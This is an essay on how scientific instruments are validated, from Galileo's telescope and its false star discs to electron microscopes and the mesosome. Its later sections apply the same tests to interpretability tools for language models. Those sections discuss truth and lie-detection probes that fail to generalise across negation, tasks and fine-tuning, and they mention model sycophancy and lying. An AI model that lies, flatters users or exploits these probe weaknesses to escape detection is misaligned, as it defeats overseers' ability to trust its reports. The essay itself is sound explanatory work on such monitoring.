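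Kitcher's own version uses only GS1 and GS2. Magnus added GS3 because GS2 is too easy to satisfy. If inspectors have tested a grocery scale up to 30 pounds and nobody has ever considered how it behaves at 40, there are no prevailing reasons to expect trouble at 40, so GS2 holds only because nobody has looked into the matter. A sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that the scale will still work, such as evidence that its spring stretches evenly well beyond the tested load. Magnus saw no compelling reason to refuse this demand. Even the comparison between Venice and London meets it, since Galileo's contemporaries had positive reasons to think that light behaves the same way in Italy and England.

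Magnus thinks the positive reason for trusting an instrument on unfamiliar objects can be quite ordinary. The same microscope shows both the date on a penny and a paramecium (a single-celled pond creature), and even if the user changes the lens, the new one may be made of the same glass and ground in the same way. Magnus also counts as support Galileo's efforts to distribute telescopes that gave increasingly consistent results, although this support is weaker than it sounds because Galileo sent them mostly to princes and cardinals.

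### From the eye to the electron microscope

Investigators can repeat this argument with a series of instruments, using each one they trust to check the next, just as the naked eye was used to check the telescope. They can check a low-power microscope against details that a keen eye can just make out, then use a series of ever finer metal grids to extend the comparison past the limit of eyesight. Once they trust the optical microscope, they can use it to check an electron microscope by comparing the coarser features of a specimen that both show, down to the finest detail visible with light.

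This procedure tests a new instrument only on features that the old one can show, which are rarely the features people need the new one for. A light microscope can't normally separate details much closer together than about 200 nanometres, while electron microscopes show details at least a hundred times finer. Suppose that preparing a specimen shifts its parts by 20 nanometres. The two microscopes would still agree about everything the light microscope can show, but the electron microscope's image of a structure 30 nanometres wide might be badly distorted. Magnus writes that there is no good reason to think the electron microscope misleads people "just beyond" the limits of what they can check. That seems right, but the argument is much weaker for features a hundred times smaller.

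Confidence also declines with each step in the chain. If each of three steps has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is about 86%. That is still fairly high, and far better than having no connection to eyesight.

### The tree and its reflection

The best-known opponent of this reasoning is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that people can accept a scientific theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes. Someone who sees a tree reflected in a lake is entitled to call the reflection a picture of the tree because they can also look at the tree and work out how the tree, the reflection and their own position are related. With a paramecium, they have only the microscope image. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) argues that anyone who says this image has the same kind of relation to a real creature is "postulating" the relation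 rather than observing it.

Van Fraassen compares microscope images to rainbows, which he calls public hallucinations. A rainbow is public because many people see it and cameras record it. But two people standing apart see it in different places, so there is no coloured arch out there that they are both looking at. Only the arrangement of sun, cloud and observer stays constant, with an angle of 42 degrees. Unlike a rainbow, a microscope image can consistently be treated as a picture of a real thing, but van Fraassen argues that this doesn't oblige anyone to believe it is one.

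The objection does not really apply to Galileo's moons. Van Fraassen counts them as observable because an astronaut near Jupiter could see them unaided, though Magnus notes how odd it would have been to tell Galileo's contemporaries that the case for the moons rested on space travel. The objection is also modest, since Van Fraassen regards agnosticism about paramecia as permissible, not compulsory, and says he would not much mind if people trusted the optical microscope but not the electron microscope.

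He is right that nobody observes the relation between the image and an unseen object. But where the ranges of the eye and the instrument overlap, people can observe that relation for objects just large enough to see, and they postulate that it continues a little further. Every inference from examined cases to unexamined ones has this form, including the inference that a tree on an unvisited shore has an ordinary reflection. A sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that the relation breaks down at the limit of human eyesight in particular. Votsis (2025) goes further in *Grounded empiricism*, arguing that the senses owe their credibility to principles that some instruments also satisfy. If so, the eye has no privileged status.

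Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, raises a different objection, that Kitcher's case for realism fails whichever way one understands "representation". A more cautious view survives, which uses the Galilean strategy to conclude that unseen things exist, but not that scientific pictures of them match them even approximately. The distinction matters because the telescope soon produced readings that were right about the existence of their objects but wildly wrong about their appearance.

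### The sizes of the stars

In *The Sidereal Messenger* Galileo wrote that stars, unlike planets, show no round outline through the telescope. In 1614 the German astronomer Simon Marius reported that the brighter stars clearly looked round, and was surprised that Galileo had missed it. Galileo soon saw the discs too. *On the telescopic disks of stars* (Graney and Grayson, 2010) reports that in 1617 he recorded widths of 6 and 4 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) for the two stars of Mizar. In the *Dialogue* he gave widths of 5 arcseconds for a bright star and five-sixths of an arcsecond for the faintest stars visible to the naked eye.

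Galileo took the discs for the bodies of the stars and used them to calculate distances. The Sun looks about 1,800 arcseconds wide. If a bright star is the same size as the Sun but looks 5 arcseconds wide, it must be 1,800 ÷ 5 = 360 times as far away. The same method put the faintest stars at 2,160 times the Sun's distance. *Objects In Telescope Are Farther Than They Appear* (Graney, 2008) points out that even the nearest stars are almost 300,000 times as far away as the Sun. Galileo's geometry was correct, but his distances were far too small because the discs were artifacts.

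They come from diffraction, the spreading of light waves that pass through an opening. Light from a star reaches the front lens as flat waves, and in the star's exact direction the contributions from all parts of the lens arrive in step. In a direction tilted by a small angle θ, light from one edge of an opening of width *D* travels farther than light from the other edge by about *D*θ. When this difference equals one wavelength, λ, each ray from one half of the opening is half a wavelength out of step with a partner from the other half, and they cancel. For a slit, the first darkness therefore falls at θ = λ/*D*. A round opening has less width towards its top and bottom, and the full calculation puts the first dark ring at 1.22 λ/*D* from the centre. The bright disc inside the ring is twice as wide:

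disc diameter = 2.44 λ/*D*.

For green light of 550 nanometres and an opening of 20 millimetres, this gives

2.44 × (550 × 10⁻⁹ m) ÷ 0.020 m ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ radians ≈ 14 arcseconds.

The formula does not include the star's size. A star like the Sun at the distance of the nearest stars would really be about 1,800 ÷ 300,000 = 0.006 arcseconds wide, so the disc would be more than 2,000 times too big. The few giant stars that look largest from Earth are about 0.05 arcseconds across, and for them the disc would still be more than 200 times too big.

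Twenty millimetres is a reasonable round figure for the working opening of Galileo's telescopes. The full width of a surviving lens can overstate the opening, because Galileo covered the outer part of his lenses. Museo Galileo's *Galileo's telescope* gives the front lens of the surviving 14-power instrument as 51 millimetres wide, but Zik and Hon's *Galileo's Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope* gives its working opening as 26 millimetres, and that of the 21-power telescope as 16. The cracked lens that Museo Galileo's *Galileo's objective lens* connects with the discovery of Jupiter's moons is 38 millimetres across, and Galileo may have covered part of that as well.

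| Opening | Disc out to the first dark ring |
|---|---|
| 16 mm | 17 arcseconds |
| 20 mm | 14 arcseconds |
| 26 mm | 11 arcseconds |
| 38 mm | 7 arcseconds |

Galileo's 4 to 6 arcseconds are smaller than these figures because the disc fades towards its edge and the eye sees only the brighter part. The eye sees more of the disc when the star is bright, so bright stars looked bigger. George Airy, who published the full theory in 1835, calculated how far from the centre the light falls to a half and to a tenth of its central strength. For a 26-millimetre opening, his results give widths of about 4.6 arcseconds for a star seen only down to half strength and 7.7 for one seen down to a tenth. *On the Accuracy of Galileo's Observations* (Graney 2007) fits the brightness curves to Mizar. If Mizar's fainter star appears 4 arcseconds wide in such a telescope, the brighter one should appear 7.3 wide,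 reasonably close to Galileo's 6.

Galileo measured the false discs that stars showed in his telescope fairly accurately. Bad glass did not cause them, since laboratory tests reported in *TELESCOPES OF GALILEO* found that his lenses came close to the diffraction limit. Covering the outer part of a lens removed distortions from badly shaped glass and sharpened the view of planets, but it also enlarged the false discs of stars.

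The same instrument measured many other things accurately. The disc forms around the star's true direction, so it doesn't disturb measurements of position. Galileo put the two stars of Mizar 15 arcseconds apart, and the modern value is 14.4. By 1613 he was measuring the positions of Jupiter's moons to within about 2 arcseconds. He could also measure Jupiter's width, because blurring matters far less for a planet about 40 arcseconds wide than for a star 0.006 arcseconds wide. He found that Jupiter was 41.5 arcseconds wide one month and 39.25 a few months later, as the planet moved away.

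The tests on the ground had not prepared anyone for this. A window one metre wide, seen from 27 kilometres away, spans less than 8 arcseconds, so the blur in the view from the Janiculum must have been about as wide as the windows. It did little harm because the guests were counting the windows and not measuring them. Counting moons was the same kind of task. Measuring a point of light was not, and hardly anything that people looked at by day was a point of light. (A lamp behind a one-millimetre hole, a kilometre away on a dark night, would have done nicely.)

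This is a problem for the Galilean strategy as Magnus states it. Nobody in 1617 had a good reason to expect the telescope to fail on the sizes of stars in particular, so GS2 was satisfied. The everyday version of GS3 was satisfied too, since Galileo used the same tube and glass for the palace, Jupiter and Mizar. Zik and Hon believe that he also had an unpublished theory of his lenses. If so, it was a theory of refraction and could not have predicted diffraction. GS1 failed because the familiar objects didn't include the right kind of case. Treating "the telescope" as a single method hides this. People need to make the argument separately for counting, position and size, and for size they also need to say how large the object is compared with the blur.

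Galileo's figures gave reason to doubt the stars' discs. His method put the two stars of Mizar about 300 and 450 times as far away as the Sun. At those distances, if the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer star should swing nearly four arcminutes to either side of the farther one each year. The pair stays about 15 arcseconds apart, and an observer with Galileo's skill could have noticed the discrepancy within weeks. But someone who trusted the discs could conclude instead that the Earth stands still. Marius took the discs as support for Tycho's system, and *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (2010) describes how Giovanni Battista Riccioli later used them against Copernicus.

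Other observers found evidence that the discs were not the bodies of stars. In 1659 Christiaan Huygens reported that the discs shrank when he put smoked glass in the light path, which a star's body should not do. John Flamsteed, later England's Astronomer Royal, was not persuaded and suggested that the soot let through only thin rays. Edmond Halley gave a better argument in 1720. When the Moon passes in front of a bright star, the star disappears all at once. The Moon moves across the sky by about half an arcsecond per second, so a star 4 arcseconds wide should take about seven seconds to fade. William Herschel then showed that a wider telescope opening makes the discs smaller. Graney and Grayson's history suggests that a complete explanation did not come until Airy, more than two centuries after Galileo measured Mizar.

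### Probes for truth

Researchers who study language models face a similar problem with probes that separate true statements from false ones. They hope such a probe could detect when a model outputs a statement that its own activations represent as false, perhaps even on questions that no person can answer. But they can train the probe only on statements whose truth they already know. They therefore train it on one kind of statement and test whether it still works on another kind whose truth they also know.

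One early check used negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth classifiers on models' activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tried such classifiers on negated versions of the statements, and the classifiers failed to generalize, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). This was a serious failure because a truth detector should still work when a statement contains the word "not".

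The newer studies mostly report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. A probe can rank statements well and still set the cutoff between "true" and "false" in the wrong place, so an AUROC of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of its answers are right.

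Poulis and colleagues repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers. They trained probes on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same type. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. Their answers were consistently reversed, as they would be if the probes detected whether the city and the country belong together. That property coincides with truth in the training statements, but negation reverses the relationship. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well, so the choice of layer matters here much as the width of the opening mattered for the telescope.

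Other crossings gave a mixture of results in the same model:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| City statements, layers 4 to 10 | The same kind with "not" | about 0 |
| Sums with one operation, layer 25 | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting how many of two cities are in a country | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |

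Oddly, the probe transferred from arithmetic to geography but not from two cities to five. Poulis and colleagues explain that with two cities the model can check both facts without keeping a count. The 0.82 shows that information about truth was available in the harder task, but not where the probe trained on the easier task was reading. The statements also got longer as the task got harder, which may have contributed to the failure. The four models in the study were fairly small, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

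Probes seem to carry over between some subjects but not others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes carried over among three sets of factual questions but generally failed on new tasks. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions carried over better than those trained on city locations, apparently because definitions cover more varied topics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Wording can matter too, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) attributes the probes' success to a superficial resemblance between statements.

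*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of material, and probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's. But a probe trained on an unusual type of lying, called "expectation inverted", scored about 0.28 on those five, well below guessing. A probe trained on everything together did well everywhere. A probe's failure to carry over therefore doesn't show that the model has no general representation of truth. Many different weighted sums can fit one narrow set of training statements, and training may settle on one that works only there.

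The same work found that further training can change where a probe works. Probes carried over between ordinary truth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) much better in base models than in the chat models developers train from them. A researcher who validated a probe on the base model would therefore have to validate it again on the chat model.

GS3 requires a positive reason to expect a general signal for truth, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one. In its training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the next words better. A one-layer model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false in a form that a simple probe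 could read. This gives researchers a reason to look for such a signal in larger models, and experiments on pretrained models supported the pattern. It is a weaker reason to trust a particular probe, which may be detecting something else, as the city probes were.

A good check therefore has to leave out whole kinds of cases, not only individual examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this for lie detection in four models. Each model has about 450 statements with 6 to 12 transcripts apiece, and no statement appears in both training and testing, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing statements. The paper also scores each probe on types of lies that were absent from its training data, to test whether it detects lying in general.

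Even this test uses cases that can be checked, because somebody knows which replies are lies. Passing it is like finding that a telescope tested in Venice also works in London. Failure is more informative. Suppose a probe reports "true" for 98% of true statements and 2% of false ones, so that a report of "true" multiplies the odds of truth by 49 (the likelihood ratio). If negating the statements completely reverses the probe's reports, a report of "true" on a negated statement divides the odds by 49. A user who didn't know about this reversal would be better off without the probe.

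### What to compare on the two sides

Nobody can list every difference that might matter, as the star discs show. These are the ones that mattered in the cases above, or easily could have:

- **The kind of reading.** Counting windows is good preparation for counting moons, and poor preparation for measuring stars.
- **The size of the feature next to the instrument's own blur.** Jupiter was several times wider than the blur, and the stars were far narrower.
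- **The distance from the last check.** An electron microscope that agrees with a light microscope at 200 nanometres has not yet passed any test at 2.
- **The settings.** These include the opening of a telescope, the layer that a probe reads, and also the prompt, since Poulis and colleagues found that merely asking the model whether a statement was correct changed which probe worked.
- **Whatever accompanies the feature in the familiar cases.** If true statements always pair a city with its own country, a probe can learn the pairing and ignore the truth.
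- **The difficulty of the case.** A model may have a shortcut for two cities that is useless for five.
- **The state of the object.** Further training can change a model enough to spoil a probe that used to work on it.
- **What the observer already knows.** Familiarity helped people with the palace but not with Saturn.

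## Second test: repeat the observation with other observers and other instruments

Even if investigators can't show that the sky is similar enough to a palace, or a new question to an old one, they can repeat the observation with something changed. The change may be small, such as a second person at the same eyepiece, or large, such as an instrument that works on different physics. Repeating the observation can expose only errors that differ between the two attempts, so the value of an agreement depends on what the investigators changed.

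### Jupiter's moons, May to December 1610

At least five parties saw Jupiter's moons before the end of 1610, and Biagioli finds that none had Galileo's direct help. The merchant Antonio Santini saw them in Venice in May, Kepler in Prague in late August and September, Thomas Harriot in England in October, and Nicolas Peiresc and Joseph Gaultier in France in November. The Jesuits in Rome began seeing them on 22 November.

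Kepler's test changed the least, since only the observers were new. He used a telescope that Galileo had made and sent to the Elector of Cologne, so any flaw in Galileo's lenses was still there. Each observer drew what he saw in chalk, out of sight of the others, and they compared the drawings afterwards. Galileo's English translator notes that Kepler and his friends saw three of the four moons, but could not make out what Galileo had described beside Saturn.

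The observers draw separately so that neither can influence what the other reports. If they talked first, no number of matches would count as evidence. Suppose two people working separately only imagine three spots in a line with Jupiter, and each spot is equally likely to fall on either side. They will put the same number on the left about 31% of the time, so a match on one night means little. Four matches in four nights would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.

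Santini used a telescope he had built himself, so both the observer and the instrument were different. He reported to Galileo that he saw all four moons east of Jupiter on 20 September, and one on one side and three on the other on the 23rd. Galileo could compare both arrangements with his own log.

The Jesuits used telescopes from Santini and others that the Jesuit Paolo Lembo had devised without an outside example. They took so long to confirm Jupiter's moons that Santini joked to Galileo in October that they were holding out for a free telescope. The delay was probably due to the telescopes they had, because even Lembo's improved ones showed the moons only when the sky was very clear. Kepler's earlier ten-power telescope had not shown them at all. Failing to see the moons is evidence against their existence only if the telescope could have shown them. If a telescope would show them on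 one night in twenty, a night without a sighting lowers the odds that they exist by just 5%.

After four nights of successful observations of Jupiter's moons, the senior Jesuit mathematician, Christoph Clavius, still wrote that "we are not sure whether they are planets or not". He confirmed the moons on 17 December, when his colleagues had nearly three weeks of recorded positions.

Those positions were better evidence than any single sighting. A scratch or bubble stays put in the glass, and if it produces spots beside Jupiter it should produce them beside Venus too. Galileo's four spots stayed with Jupiter, each within its own limits and with its own period. By modern figures, the innermost circles Jupiter in 1.77 days at a distance of 5.9 times the planet's radius, and the outermost in 16.7 days at 26.3 times. In 1619 Kepler published a rule for the planets, that the period grows as the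 distance to the power 3/2. For the two moons it gives

(26.3 ÷ 5.9)^(3/2) ≈ 9.4, and 16.7 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 9.4.

There is no reason to expect a flaw in a lens to produce motions that fit a law of planetary motion, let alone one that nobody had published yet. Feyerabend answered arguments from regularity by pointing out that rainbows are regular too. But a rainbow moves with the observer, while observers in Venice and Prague see Jupiter's moons in the same arrangement on any given night.

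Repeating observations with other observers and telescopes could not expose a fault in the design that all the telescopes shared, such as the one that made stars appear as discs. Galileo and Marius, working in different countries with different lenses, both saw these false discs and took them for the bodies of stars.

### Turning the tube

Another way to find a fault in an instrument is to move one part and see what moves with it. Christoph Scheiner, a Jesuit mathematician at Ingolstadt, did this in 1611 after seeing dark spots on the Sun. He had other people look in case the spots were in his eye, and they saw them too. He then checked for a flaw in the glass by trying several telescopes and by turning and shifting the tube. A speck on a lens would have turned with the tube, but the spots kept their places on the Sun's face when he turned it, and over the following days they moved slowly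 across the Sun.

Turning the tube is an easy check that works very well for dirt, scratches and bubbles, but it cannot detect a fault that is the same all the way round. A round lens makes a star appear as a round disc, which looks the same however far the observer turns the tube. To show that the telescope produces the disc, an observer has to change the width of the opening, as Herschel eventually did. The spikes in the Webb telescope's pictures are easier to trace to the instrument because its mirror and struts are not round. If the telescope rolls, the spikes turn with it relative to the stars.

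Scheiner's checks showed that the apparatus wasn't producing the spots, but not what the spots were. He thought they were small bodies circling the Sun. Galileo replied that they narrowed as they neared the Sun's edge, as marks on a globe do. A mark 60 degrees round from the middle of a globe looks half its true width, whereas a round body passing well in front of the globe would keep its shape. Both men accepted that the spots were real, but settling their disagreement required a different kind of measurement.

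### Dots in a blood platelet

In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. The philosopher Hacking (1983), who defends what people see with these instruments in *Microscopes*, thinks Bichat was being sensible. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether certain globules, which were artifacts of the instrument, belonged to living material. Comparing one light microscope with another was a poor way to settle such a question, because lenses of the same kind blur and colour an image in similar ways.

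Hacking's main example compares instruments that have much less in common. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets appear to contain small dark dots. Biologists called them dense bodies, which means only that they block electrons. The dots might have mattered to the biology of blood, or they might have been artifacts of the electron microscope. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts.

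The investigators mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, so that anyone could find the same slice again. They used an electron microscope to record where the dots were. They then picked slices with striking arrangements of dots, treated them with a fluorescent stain, and viewed them under a microscope that detects only the light the stain gives off. The dots were in the same places. Within five minutes of examining the pictures, Skaer knew he had been wrong.

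Electrons passing through a slice and a stain giving off light are almost unrelated processes. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. This argument works even if nobody knows what the dots are, though Hacking grants that it is not conclusive. He compares it to the reasoning of a driver who sees dark patches on a hot road from several positions and decides, usually correctly, that they are puddles.

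Van Fraassen, who recommends agnosticism about what microscopes show, denies that the two observations were independent. Larraín (2024), in *Should We Believe in Cells, or Just Remain Agnostic About Them?*, reports the objection that people may have used one microscope to calibrate the other until both showed the same thing. This is a fair worry about whether dots appear at all. Hacking mentions that not every technique shows the dense bodies, and an investigator who tries ten stains, each with a 10% chance of producing false dots, has a 65% chance that at least one will. The objection is much less plausible as an explanation of where the dots appeared, because adjusting a microscope on other specimens does not determine which corner of a new slice will contain three dots and which will contain none.

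### What a second report is worth

Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, points out that people apply the microscopist's rule to witnesses too. Seventeenth-century English gentlemen borrowed it from the courts, where several witnesses counted for more than one, to decide which reports of experiments to believe. Courts also worry about witnesses who have conferred, and the odds rule shows how much conferring can weaken their combined testimony.

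In the earlier survey of stars, an instrument with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate reported a faint companion, which raised the probability of one from 10% to about 47%. A second instrument with the same two rates now reports a companion beside the same star. If its errors have different causes, the likelihood ratios multiply:

8 × 8 = 64, so the posterior odds are 64 to 9, or about 88%.

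Of 1,000 stars, 100 have companions. Both instruments detect 64 of these companions, and both falsely report one for only 9 of the other 900 stars. But if the second instrument shares all the errors of the first, its reports always match the first one's, and the probability that a reported companion is real stays at 47%.

Most real pairs of instruments are only partly independent. Suppose the second instrument repeats the first one's result for some share of stars and works independently for the rest.

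| Share of stars on which it repeats the first | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability after two reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 88% |
| 10% | 35 | 79% |
| 25% | 21 | 70% |
| 50% | 13 | 59% |
| All | 8 | 47% |

An overlap of only 10% cuts the likelihood ratio by nearly half, because it raises the number of stars for which both instruments give a false result from 9 to 17. Independent instruments so rarely give a false result for the same star that even a small common fault accounts for much of their false agreement.

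Adding more instruments does not necessarily fix this. Suppose that for the same 10% of stars, every instrument repeats the first one's result. If three out of three instruments report a companion, the probability that it is real is about 85%, but if ten out of ten do, the probability drops to about 66%. Ten independent instruments, each with an 80% detection rate, would all detect a real companion only about 11% of the time, so unanimous detection is a sign that the instruments are repeating the first one's result.

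These calculations treat a report as a simple yes or no, but Skaer's pictures agreed in far more detail. A slice of platelet two micrometres across has room for about 80 spots that a light microscope can tell apart. There are about 24 million ways to place five dots among 80 spots, so two unrelated sets of false dots would hardly ever coincide. But if there is even a 1% chance that something in the slice itself makes false dots that both block electrons and take up the stain, the likelihood ratio is nearer 100, because that is a much more likely cause of a false match than luck.

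Different methods can also agree on a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* describes how the physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (about 6.022 × 10²³). If molecules did not exist, it would be hard to explain why so many different methods gave roughly the same answer.

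### The mesosome

From about 1960, biologists believed that some bacteria contained a mesosome, a bag of membrane. They saw it repeatedly and under various conditions, but by the mid-1980s they had concluded that the way they prepared the specimens had created it.

Nobody could check the mesosome with a light microscope, because bacteria are too small to show such detail. An electron microscope works in a vacuum, so cells need extensive preparation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, microscopists fixed the cells with a chemical, usually osmium tetroxide, and used substances such as glycol to protect them from freezing water. Some then embedded the cells and cut them into very thin slices, while others froze them fast and cracked them open along their membranes. Mesosomes at first appeared in many such preparations, but over time more and more observers failed to find them.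 Experiments eventually showed that the fixing chemicals damage membranes and that observers had been seeing this damage.

Philosophers have argued ever since about what this means for robustness, their name for agreement among independent methods. In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued that robustness fails in the case of the mesosome. As Culp (1994) summarizes his argument in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists treated pictures from a variety of techniques as support for the mesosome for fifteen years, then decided that the techniques had produced it. Rasmussen held that they had not used robustness to decide between conflicting observations, and that they had judged experiments partly by whether the results matched their expectations.

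Culp answered that Rasmussen had read too little of the research. On a fuller reading, according to the abstract of *Defending Robustness*, the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and microscopists were right to be guided by it. But this defence requires someone to judge which of two conflicting bodies of data is more robust, and nobody has produced a way to measure that. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues further that evidence from different techniques often conflicts, and that when it agrees, it is hard to tell whether the techniques were independent.

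Hudson, in *Mesosomes* (1999), criticised Culp on different grounds. He thinks that robustness played no part, and that microscopists who had relied on it would never have believed in mesosomes. By his account, they asked instead whether the process behind a picture was reliable. At first they had reason to think it was, but later they learned that the fixing chemicals produced mesosomes. Marcel Weber, another philosopher, sees that last step as an ordinary discovery that one thing caused another, of the kind experimenters make every day.

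Hudson and Weber seem closest to what actually settled the matter, since a demonstrated cause is far better evidence of an artifact than a tally of pictures for and against. But their account does not make agreement useless. It shows that people were counting the wrong thing. Slicing a cell and cracking it open are different methods if the worry is damage from the knife. If the worry is the fixing chemical and both cells have had the same dose, they amount to one method. Even an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope would not be independent in this respect if the same chemical had already distorted the specimen. (Dense bodies show up in the electron microscope without any staining or other preparation, which is a considerable point in their favour.)

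Hacking is right that biologists can use a microscope well without knowing much optics. But to judge whether two instruments share an error, they need to know what errors each one can produce, including those introduced when the specimen is prepared.

The mesosome never passed another sort of check, because nobody ever managed to isolate one. Biologists can spin broken cells in a centrifuge and recover mitochondria, the parts that supply a cell with energy, more or less whole. They can then measure the chemical activity that mitochondria should have.

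### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who study neural networks can easily repeat an observation. A sparse autoencoder starts its training from random numbers, so they can change only those numbers, train another, and see whether the same features appear.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test with two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers paired the features one to one and compared their directions in the space of activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a pair as the same feature if the similarity was at least 0.7 both in the part that detects the feature and in the part that rebuilds the activations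 from it. Only 42% of features met this standard. For a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The matches are not luck, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, like that of Pythia's activations, typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The failures to match are harder to interpret. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had still appeared in no other run, and many of these made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well, yet the feature paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only one run would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

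Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model, the number of features and the rule for a match were all different. More training reduced the share of features that almost never recur, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens (pieces of text).

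Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activations almost equally well yet have few closely matching features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of their features closely matched features in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

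A feature that fails to recur is not necessarily an artifact. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the space. They reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 equally real features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. In GPT-2, removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. An unstable feature may therefore be one arbitrary way of describing something real but minor.

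A feature can also recur in every run and still be a product of the method. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, so that its activation for a red square is the sum of a "red" arrow and a "square" arrow, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An autoencoder can rebuild this activation from two features, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It can also use one "red square" feature that points between them, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty on total strength, which favours the single feature. Others limit how many features can be active at once, which also favours it. With two colours and two shapes, both schemes need four features in all, so the separate scheme doesn't make up for this by needing fewer. The penalty or limit is the same in every run, whatever the random start, so "red square" could appear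 in 96 runs out of 96 even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

Retrained autoencoders are therefore not independent instruments. They read the same activations, from the same text, and rely on the same assumption that a few directions added together will describe them. If a feature recurs, the random start didn't cause it, but the other possible causes remain. Multiplying the odds by 8 for each of 96 runs would be a mistake, just as it would be for 96 people looking through one telescope. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, one of the older autoencoders that penalise total strength had 81% stable features, against 52% for the main type, yet it rebuilt the activations less accurately.

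Replacing the autoencoder with a probe is a less independent check than it seems, because both find directions in the same activations, and a quirk of the text that causes an error in one can easily cause an error in the other. Using different text would remove some of these shared causes of error, as would using a tool that doesn't learn features.

### Are single neurons already readable?

A neuron is one of a network's own units and outputs a single number. Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely because neurons seemed unreadable, since many respond to several unrelated things. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) challenged that view by showing that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as autoencoder features. Reading neurons doesn't require training a second model, so the results can't depend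 on an autoencoder's random start or its preference for "red square".

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the bolder claim in an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

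In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his estimates as about 90% with one main job, 7% with two related ones, and 2% to 4% unexplained.

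The main doubt about the 70% figure is what counts as one job. Sampling error is small, since a sample of 500 neurons gives the figure to within about four percentage points. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. In *I Can See Everything*, a generally favourable review, Zvi cautions that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like, because the model, the tools and the standard of success all changed.

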